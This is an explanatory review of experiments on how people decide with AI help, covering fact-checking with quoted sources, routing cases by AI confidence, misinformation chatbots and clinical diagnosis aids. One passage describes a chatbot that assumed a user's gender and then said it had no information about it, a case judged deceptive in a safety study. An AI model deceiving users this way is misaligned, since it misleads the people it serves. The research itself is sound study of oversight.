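The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded outputs that failed an automatic format check, which left about 33 per sentence on average. They used the most common rating as the AI's answer and the share of outputs with that rating as its confidence. Because there were only two possible ratings, confidence couldn't fall below 50%.

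#### Which sentences people should check

In the first wave of the study, 475 online workers checked the sentences without AI. Their individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority votes were right 80.6% of the time. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, so letting people decide everything would have lowered accuracy.

People did better than the AI on the sentences where it was least sure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those 280 to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because these sentences make up only 15% of the total. It may also be slightly overestimated, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result.

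#### Ten displays

In the next wave, the researchers tested what to show the people who receive those difficult cases. They divided a pool of workers into ten groups, averaging 72 participants each. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's search queries and results, and a third also saw the quotations it had selected. Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, its judgments ("accurate" or "inaccurate") and its confidence. Anyone who saw the reasoning also saw the search results and quotations. The tenth group saw a "debate" between two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

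| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

Search results with quotations were the only display that significantly improved accuracy over working alone (p = .023). The paper gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3% in one place and 67.3% in another. The lower figure is consistent with the separate results for right and wrong AI ratings, so the gain was probably six percentage points rather than four. The 45% in the last row is also calculated, from the other two figures in that row.

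The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and judgments helped even more when it was right, but made people perform much worse than unassisted workers when it was wrong. People also over-relied on the AI when they saw its judgment and confidence without the reasoning. Showing the judgment alone did no statistically significant harm, although the result was close to the significance threshold.

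One explanation is that the AI's research can be useful even when its conclusion is wrong. The AI may find the right web page but misread it. A person who sees the quotation can then correct the mistake, but may repeat it if they also read the AI's reasoning. In Si and colleagues' experiment, Wikipedia paragraphs had a similar advantage over ChatGPT's reasons when ChatGPT was wrong.

Search results alone made no significant difference, so the AI's selection of quotations seems to have mattered. Accuracy with the debate was 64.9%, which was also not significantly different from working alone, whether the AI's rating was right or wrong. The debate had twice as much text as the next longest display, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many people stopped paying attention. The researchers had also not trained the model to argue for a given side.

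The evidence for the quotations is weaker than the pattern suggests. Nine displays were compared against one baseline, so even if none had any effect, there would be roughly a one in five chance of at least one result this strong. The quotations were significantly better than the debate and the judgments with confidence, but not significantly better than the other displays. People also took longer with every display than when working alone.

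The best display also depends on which cases people receive. If people responded the same way to other sentences, they would be more accurate with the AI's reasoning and judgments than with quotations alone once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. But on the high-confidence sentences, the AI was more accurate than people with any of the displays, so it made sense to let it decide those alone. This routing left people with the cases where the AI's judgments were most likely to mislead them.

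#### Routing and evidence together

Jain and colleagues then showed 264 people the search results and quotations and had them rate the low-confidence sentences, collecting enough ratings to take majority votes. The votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. With the AI deciding the rest, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for sending those sentences to unassisted people.

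This is complementary performance on a realistic task where the AI is more accurate than people overall. The contribution of the quotations is less certain, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again and no unassisted group worked at the same time. Some of the extra two points may have come from practice.

### When people get better at the task

In the final wave, people from the same pool rated all 1,918 sentences, with an average of 471 in each of four groups. Many had done similar work before. Unassisted individual accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 difficult sentences. The 74.1% is slightly higher than the 73.3% people had reached with quotations in the earlier wave.

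The quotations no longer made a significant difference. Overall accuracy was 90.3% when the difficult sentences went to unassisted people and 90.5% when they went to people with quotations. The full display, with reasoning, judgments and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = .004).

Practised checkers may have found the same sources themselves. They also had more accuracy to lose by following the AI's judgments, which were still right on only 60.5% of those sentences. But the researchers did not randomly assign experience. More capable workers may have been more likely to return, and the same person could take part in several of the final groups.

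Offering a bonus for accurate work did not produce the same benefit as practice. In a separate comparison, the bonus brought no significant improvement overall and did not reduce over-reliance on the display with reasoning and judgments. Among people offered the bonus, those with quotations scored 72.4% and those without scored 68.9%, a difference that was not significant.

A display that helps new staff in a test may therefore be the wrong one for the same staff a year later. Suppose a bank tests its screens on newly hired loan officers, finds that extracts from bank statements and employer records help, and keeps the design. As the officers learn where to look, the extracts could add reading without helping them. If the bank had chosen the full display, it could make its experienced officers' decisions worse. The model will change too, and a new version may be more accurate on the cases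 that go to people. The bank would need to repeat the comparison from time to time, with some officers deciding a sample of old files unassisted.

### Candidate answers are not evidence

Some displays give neither a single recommendation nor outside evidence. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) tested two of them. Sampura Research led the study, with co-authors at institutions including Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute. The study collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. Participants judged, for example, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and what the answer to a factual question was.

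One display showed up to three candidate answers from the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale. The answers appeared in random order, without the model's ranking or confidence. The other display used Gemini 3 Flash to divide the task into smaller questions and fill in answers where the model was confident. People could see the model's confidence and edit its answers, and they filled in any blanks themselves. Neither assistant could search the web.

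| What people saw | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy where the model alone was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62.5% | 36.7% (Claude), 36.2% (Gemini) |
| Claude's candidate answers | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini's smaller questions | 64.5% | 21.8% |

These figures are for the most common answer among three people. Overall accuracy barely changed with either display. People corrected far fewer of the model's errors but were more accurate where the model was right, by 7.3 percentage points with the candidate answers and 11.5 with the smaller questions. The researchers recruited for each condition separately and have no record of random assignment, so differences between the participants may explain part of the change.

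Hiding the ranking did not stop people from favouring the model's first choice. On questions about deception, when that choice was wrong but the list also contained the right answer, only 11% of those who picked a listed answer picked the right one. The figure was 16% when people had to say which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Both tasks had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about half the time. The rationales for the model's first choice were probably more persuasive.

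In one case, a chatbot had told a user that people in the user's demographic were statistically less likely to develop eating disorders, which assumed that the user was male. It then said that it had no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted people recognised the second message as deceptive. The assisted group saw a rationale for each answer. The rationale for "not deceptive" was that the chatbot truthfully lacked the information, and the rationale for "deceptive" cited the earlier assumption. Two of the three assisted people still chose "not deceptive".

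The model's answers to the smaller questions could also contain a recommendation. For one pair of replies, the model had already answered which was more empathetic and which was better overall. All three assisted people agreed with it, whereas all three unassisted people had chosen the other reply, which was correct. On questions about cultural knowledge, the model filled in 96% of the answers, so people mostly reviewed its work.

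The contrast with Google DeepMind's quotations is clearest on factual questions, where the candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 percentage points. The assistant had no web search, so it could offer only information from the model's training and arguments for its answers. A quotation from a web page gives a person something to check the answer against. But the two studies used different tasks, models and participants, so this comparison does not prove that the missing sources caused the drop in accuracy.

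Google DeepMind's success with routing didn't carry over to these tasks either. Unassisted people were right and Claude was wrong on 12.7% of items, so perfect routing would have raised accuracy from Claude's 65.3% to 78.0%. Across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and ways of pairing people with models, even the routing rule that did best on the test items averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model. The models' confidence did not reliably predict which items people would do better on.

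### What happens when the AI is gone

Evidence might also help people learn to judge cases themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) examined how well people later judged cases without help, after using a chatbot that supplied evidence but also argued for an answer.

The 67 participants who completed the study attended three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with the chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items without help. The chatbot used GPT-4o and web search, and was instructed to persuade people who were wrong and reinforce the views of people who were right. The researchers had removed the items the chatbot had misclassified, so the study doesn't show how people handle its errors.

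| When people judged the news | Result |
|---|---|
| With the chatbot, compared with just before | About 21 percentage points higher |
| Before the chat, week 4 compared with week 0 | 6.8 points lower, not significant |
| New items after the chat, week 4 compared with week 0 | 15.3 points lower, significant |

The chatbot improved people's accuracy on the items they discussed with it, but they did not get better at judging news on their own. Their unaided accuracy fell after the chat, almost entirely on fake items. It changed less at the start of sessions, which suggests that people partly recovered between sessions. The larger fall after the chat may therefore reflect tiredness or short-term dependence rather than a lasting loss of skill.

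Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so the researchers could not measure the skilling effect that Wang and Baiocchi define. That would have required a group that judged the same news over the four weeks and never had assistance. Boredom or harder items in later sessions could also have lowered the scores.

The researchers also compared chatbots' conversation styles with people's unaided judgement, measured before each chat. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes (a correlation of 0.46). Those whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start tended to be worse (−0.31), as did those whose chatbot compared the story with known facts (−0.40). In MIT's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, Danry says that AIs that "tell" are more likely to make people reliant, while those that "ask" are better at helping people learn.

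These correlations can't establish that asking questions caused the better judgement. The chatbot had different instructions for people who were right and people who were wrong, so skilled participants would have had different conversations from the start. Asking questions was also weakly associated with lower accuracy during the chat itself. A loan officer in training might accept lower accuracy while learning, but an applicant whose file the officer is deciding that day would be better served by whichever display produces the right answer.

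## Staged tests with doctors

Most participants in the experiments described so far were online workers or students, with little experience of the task and little at stake. Doctors may respond differently to the same assistance. They can recognise some wrong answers that would fool a lay person, and they often have information the AI lacks, such as a patient's symptoms when the AI has seen only a scan. They also have habits, and a radiologist used to reading scans quickly may not stop to study a chart.

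The risk of being sued also gives doctors a reason to follow an AI, even when they think it is wrong. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who overrule an AI are more likely to lose a malpractice case. *When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* (2026) describes a mock trial of a radiologist who dismissed an AI's warning before the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Jurors' views of the radiologist's liability depended heavily on how often the radiologist had reviewed the scan. Experiments on old scans largely lack this legal pressure, so they may underestimate how often doctors would follow an AI in practice.

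### Who accepts a bare recommendation

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, tested the recommendation stage on its own. Thirteen ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 images of eardrums. Three months later they diagnosed the same images in a new order, with the AI's answer on the screen but no confidence value or heatmap. For the main diagnosis, they chose between chronic infection with a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, and neither. The AI alone was right on 95 of the images.

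| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy with the AI's answer | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| Took the AI's answer when it conflicted with their first diagnosis | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| AI was right in those conflicts (calculated) | 80–83% | 87–90% | 89–93% |

The figures in the last row are calculated from the study's counts, which only give a range for each. Professors had some reason to accept the AI's answer less often, because the AI was wrong more often when they disagreed with it.

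Professors ended up less accurate than senior residents (p = .03), but their resistance to the AI seems to explain little of the difference. Professors rejected the AI's answer in 26 conflicts and were right in 11 of them. Accepting it every time would have made them right in 13 to 15, a gain of about one percentage point across all their diagnoses. They lost more accuracy by switching to a wrong diagnosis in 12 to 14 cases where their first diagnosis was right and the AI agreed with it. Rejecting the AI hurt junior residents' accuracy much more. They were right in only 8 of the 48 conflicts where they rejected its answer, and accepting it would have made them right in 32 to 40.

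Across all 1,300 diagnoses, clinicians corrected 384 errors at the second reading and introduced 46. In 33 of the 46, the first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so following the AI cannot explain the change. Yi and colleagues attribute these reversals to the ordinary variation between two readings by the same person. But the same variation must also have corrected some errors, so the AI cannot account for all 384 corrections. Practice may have contributed too, because everyone worked alone first and with the AI second. The researchers also excluded every image on which their two reference specialists disagreed, and these were probably the hardest.

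No group matched the AI's 95% accuracy. By the accuracy decomposition used earlier, the clinicians agreed with about 92% of the AI's correct answers. At that rate, they would have been less accurate than the AI even if they had corrected all its errors.

Other studies also found that doctors reject too much good advice. In *Calibrating Reliance*, more than 300 medical professionals across six diagnostic settings gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The advice raised their accuracy by only two percentage points on average, and underuse was more common and more harmful than overuse. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* examined diagnoses of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Correct AI suggestions turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one in 8% of cases, but in 16% the examiner disregarded a correct suggestion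 and got the diagnosis wrong. Like the ear professors, experts sometimes abandoned a right diagnosis that the AI supported, and they did so more often than non-experts (p = .042).

Doctors can also follow an AI too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

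| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave radiologists some protection against wrong suggestions, but far too little. These gaps combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so they are larger than the harm alone. The task may also explain part of the contrast with the ear study. A perforated eardrum looks different from an intact one, but neighbouring categories on a scale of suspicion are easy to confuse, and a doctor who is torn between two ratings has little reason to resist a suggestion.

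### Probabilities that radiologists underuse

A confidence value should help a doctor decide which recommendations to reject. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with professional radiologists, who assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's probability for each condition. They separately varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not receive.

The AI was more accurate than about three quarters of the radiologists. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy on average, but seeing the AI's probabilities did not. The probabilities improved accuracy when the AI was confident (close to 0% or 100%) and reduced it when the AI was unsure. A doctor who weighed evidence correctly would not lose accuracy on average by learning more, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's probabilities with their own evidence badly.

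Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own, the automation neglect described earlier. The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same image.

A hypothetical X-ray shows how these mistakes combine. A radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, and the AI's evidence is strong enough to multiply the odds by four. If the AI has detected something the radiologist missed, the odds should become 12 to 7, a 63% chance. A radiologist who gives the AI half the proper weight multiplies the odds by only two and reaches 46%, which is too low. But if the AI is reacting to the same faint shadow the radiologist has already considered, the estimate should stay at 30%, and the same 46% is too high.

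Underweighting the AI's advice could not by itself have cancelled the benefit. In Kong and colleagues' model of double counting, a person who gives independent evidence too little weight gains less from it but never does worse than alone. Neglect of the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologists' own is therefore needed to explain why the AI made some assessments worse. Simply training radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the underweighting but aggravate the double counting.

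This account doesn't explain why radiologists weigh evidence as they do. They may distrust a system whose reasoning they can't see, or they may have had no chance to learn how accurate it is. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists stop making these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. This is the routing by confidence described earlier for loans.

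Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* reports that AI improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others', so an average effect of zero can hide both benefit and harm to individual doctors.

### Three stages of insulin advice

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest sequence of stages with doctors. Eight clinicians recommended insulin doses from the records of 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They did this first without AI, then with the AI's dose, then with the dose and a list of the factors behind it, such as recent blood sugar readings, with at least a week between rounds. The researchers measured error as the average distance, in units of insulin, from the dose chosen by a panel of three specialists.

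| What clinicians saw | Average error | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient record only | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| Record and the AI's dose | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
| Record, dose and explanation | 0.89 units | 8.49 |

Each addition reduced the error by about the same amount, but only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically significant (p < .01). Everyone saw the explanation last, so clinicians may also have improved through practice or remembered some of the patients. The added effect of the explanation is therefore uncertain, though a small benefit would fit the pooled studies of explanations.

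Confidence rose more reliably than accuracy. Clinicians were significantly more confident when they saw the AI's dose alone (p < .001), but their accuracy did not clearly change. When the dose came with an explanation, junior clinicians (one to three years of experience) became significantly more accurate. Senior clinicians' accuracy hardly improved, but they too became more confident.

#### Explanations corrected by doctors

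The explanations were unusual because doctors had helped to correct them. The method extends SHAP by giving a contribution to each pair of features as well as to each single one. Like LIME, it fits a simple model to the outputs of the complex one. He and colleagues then added penalties for explanations that conflicted with medical knowledge:

quantity to minimise = error in imitating the model + λ₁ × penalty₁ + λ₂ × penalty₂ + …

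Each λ sets how strongly a medical rule can pull the explanation away from the best imitation of the model.

In one case, a patient's lunchtime dose had fallen from 6 units to 3 the day before, and their blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation listed this combination as a reason for a lower dose, which makes no medical sense, and the corrected version listed it as a reason for a higher one. After all the corrections, specialists judged 74.3% of the listed factors fully right, up from 52.5%.

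These ratings show that the explanations became more plausible, but not that they became more faithful. If the model did lower the dose in that situation, the correction hid a fault that the original explanation had exposed. The final text is partly a justification, which may be what a junior doctor needs to choose a dose but is a poor way to discover that the model is unsound. The accuracy result is also harder to interpret, because explanations shaped by specialists could bring clinicians closer to a specialist panel's dose without improving patients' blood sugar, which the experiment did not measure.

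In a separate test on ten cases, the researchers scrambled the explanations so that the listed factors no longer matched their effects. The benefit of the assistance shrank and sometimes became a loss, most of all for junior clinicians, who had gained the most from good explanations. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so it doesn't show how much worse the doses themselves became.

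#### When doctors already have a confidence value

The insulin study compared explanations with a bare recommendation. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter comparison. Twenty radiologists in the Netherlands, some still in training, assessed seven chest CT scans for nodules that might be cancerous. They first worked alone, then saw which nodules the AI had found, whether it classified each one as malignant, and its confidence. Half of them also saw each nodule's size, density, margins and location as an explanation.

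The radiologists changed their estimate of the chance of cancer in 32 of 140 assessments and their advice on follow-up in 12. The explanations did not significantly affect how often they changed their assessments. With ten people in each group, the study could have detected only a large effect. It also counted changes rather than correct decisions.

Trust in the AI fell significantly among radiologists who saw the explanations (p = .02). Ewals and colleagues suggest that the listed features did not always support the AI's estimate. That is unsurprising, because the features came from two expert radiologists who had described the nodules by hand, not from the AI. The participants didn't know this. The lower trust may also have been reasonable, because even when the AI labelled a nodule malignant with "high" confidence, the label had only a 38% chance of being right.

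Explanations can affect doctors' decisions as well as their trust. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports more findings from the skin-image experiment described earlier, in which physicians were harder to mislead than lay people. Clinicians performed best when they saw only the AI's prediction, and people relied on the AI more if they saw an explanation before forming their own view. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy from images, with explanations based on comparison with typical examples. Trust, reliance and performance varied from one clinician to another, so averages can mislead here too.

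Many clinical studies cannot isolate the effect of an explanation because they have no stage in which doctors see only the AI's prediction. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted how lung cancer patients would fare, first alone and then with a model's prediction and a SHAP explanation. Their accuracy in predicting whether the disease would be controlled rose from 57% to 65%. Since the physicians never saw the prediction without the explanation, we can't tell how much of the gain, if any, came from the explanation.

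### Marking the finding on the image

In medical imaging, the AI can mark the spot where it detects a problem. Like the highlighted path through a maze, the mark shows the doctor where to look and makes the AI's answer quicker to check.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared the same diagnostic advice with and without such marks. The analysis covered 222 physicians, some of whom were radiologists and the rest specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician reviewed eight chest X-rays, six of which were usable in the analysis. Some believed the advice came from an AI, and others believed it came from a human radiologist.

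With marks, the internal and emergency physicians were 5.7% more accurate (p = .042) and the radiologists 3.4% more accurate, which was not significant (p = .120). The analysis did not test whether the two gains differed, so these results do not establish that marks help non-specialists more. On the hardest X-ray, the marks seemed to help radiologists considerably too.

All the advice in the X-ray study was correct, so accuracy measured only agreement with the advice, as in the brain-teaser experiment. The study cannot show whether a mark in the wrong place would help a doctor notice an error or make the error more convincing. It also cannot show the effect of the recommendation itself, because everyone received advice. Marks barely changed physicians' confidence in their diagnoses, while radiologists were significantly more confident when they believed the advice came from an AI.

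A later study of brain scans included both the missing baseline and wrong advice. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, recruited 125 participants from ten countries to look for bleeding inside the skull. Each reviewed the same 50 cases in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction and marks on the scan. The order varied, so practice should not have favoured one stage, as it may have in the insulin and ear studies. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 participants were radiologists and 75 were other physicians or trainees, and that the AI was right on 80% of cases.

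On scans where the AI was right, showing its prediction with marks multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84, compared with no AI. Someone who would otherwise be right on 80% of those scans would be right on about 88%. This figure combines the effects of the prediction and the marks. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues report that the marks reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that did show bleeding. Participants did not read scans significantly faster with correct, marked predictions than without AI.

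The study's main conclusion is that rejecting correct advice did more damage than following wrong advice. This depends partly on how often the AI was right. With 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones, a doctor who rejects 10% of the correct ones and follows 30% of the wrong ones makes four mistakes by under-relying on the AI and three by over-relying on it. Under-reliance can therefore cause more errors even when doctors are much better at recognising good advice than bad. Yesil reports that the study counted every final decision against a correct prediction as under-reliance. To judge whether the marks help, a hospital would also need to know how often they led doctors to accept wrong predictions, and to weigh a missed bleed more heavily than a false alarm.

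### Little evidence from real care

Nearly all these results come from simulations, in which doctors judged old cases and no patient's treatment depended on the answer. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), a study of radiologists diagnosing prostate cancer, notes that very few studies examine AI assistance in real clinical decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review, still calls for prospective studies that compare a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with both an explanation and a statement of uncertainty. Most randomised trials of AI in real care have not made these comparisons.

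LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in five English NHS trusts, used AI to flag abnormal chest X-rays so that radiologists could read them sooner. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, says the flagging sped up radiologists' reports but did not significantly shorten the time from X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis. The trial tested the order in which radiologists read X-rays, not what the AI showed them about each one.

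During real consultations in Kenya, clinicians used a tool that suggested diagnoses and treatments and flagged possible problems in green, yellow or red. They were free to ignore it, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC, a British research centre. The suggestions are recommendations, and the colours work somewhat like a coarse confidence value, so comparing the whole tool with ordinary care would not show which of the two mattered.

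Evidence from practice also suggests that gains in simulations may not carry over. EMJ's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* reports on 9,954 head scans that one medical centre took in 2021. AI assistance did not significantly improve radiologists' accuracy in finding bleeding or shorten their reporting time. In the brain-scan experiment, which involved the same medical condition, correct marked advice helped considerably.

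One possible reason is that disease is much rarer in practice than in most test sets. All seven patients in the lung nodule study had cancer, and the ear study left out completely normal ears. Suppose an AI detects 95% of bleeds and wrongly flags 10% of healthy scans. If half the scans show bleeding, as they might in an experiment, about 90% of its warnings are right. If only 5% of scans show bleeding, about a third of its warnings are right. A doctor who learned to trust warnings in the experiment would trust them too much in practice, while a doctor who sees two false alarms for every real bleed may start to dismiss them all.

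*Trust Calibration, False-Alarm Burden, and Self-Reported Vigilance Behaviors Among Radiologists* (Del Gaizo, 2026) surveyed radiologists who use a brain-bleed detector in an American network that reads scans remotely. The radiologists reported many false alarms and trusted the tool only under certain conditions. A minority said they had become less vigilant since they started using it, a change that a single experimental session would be unlikely to detect.
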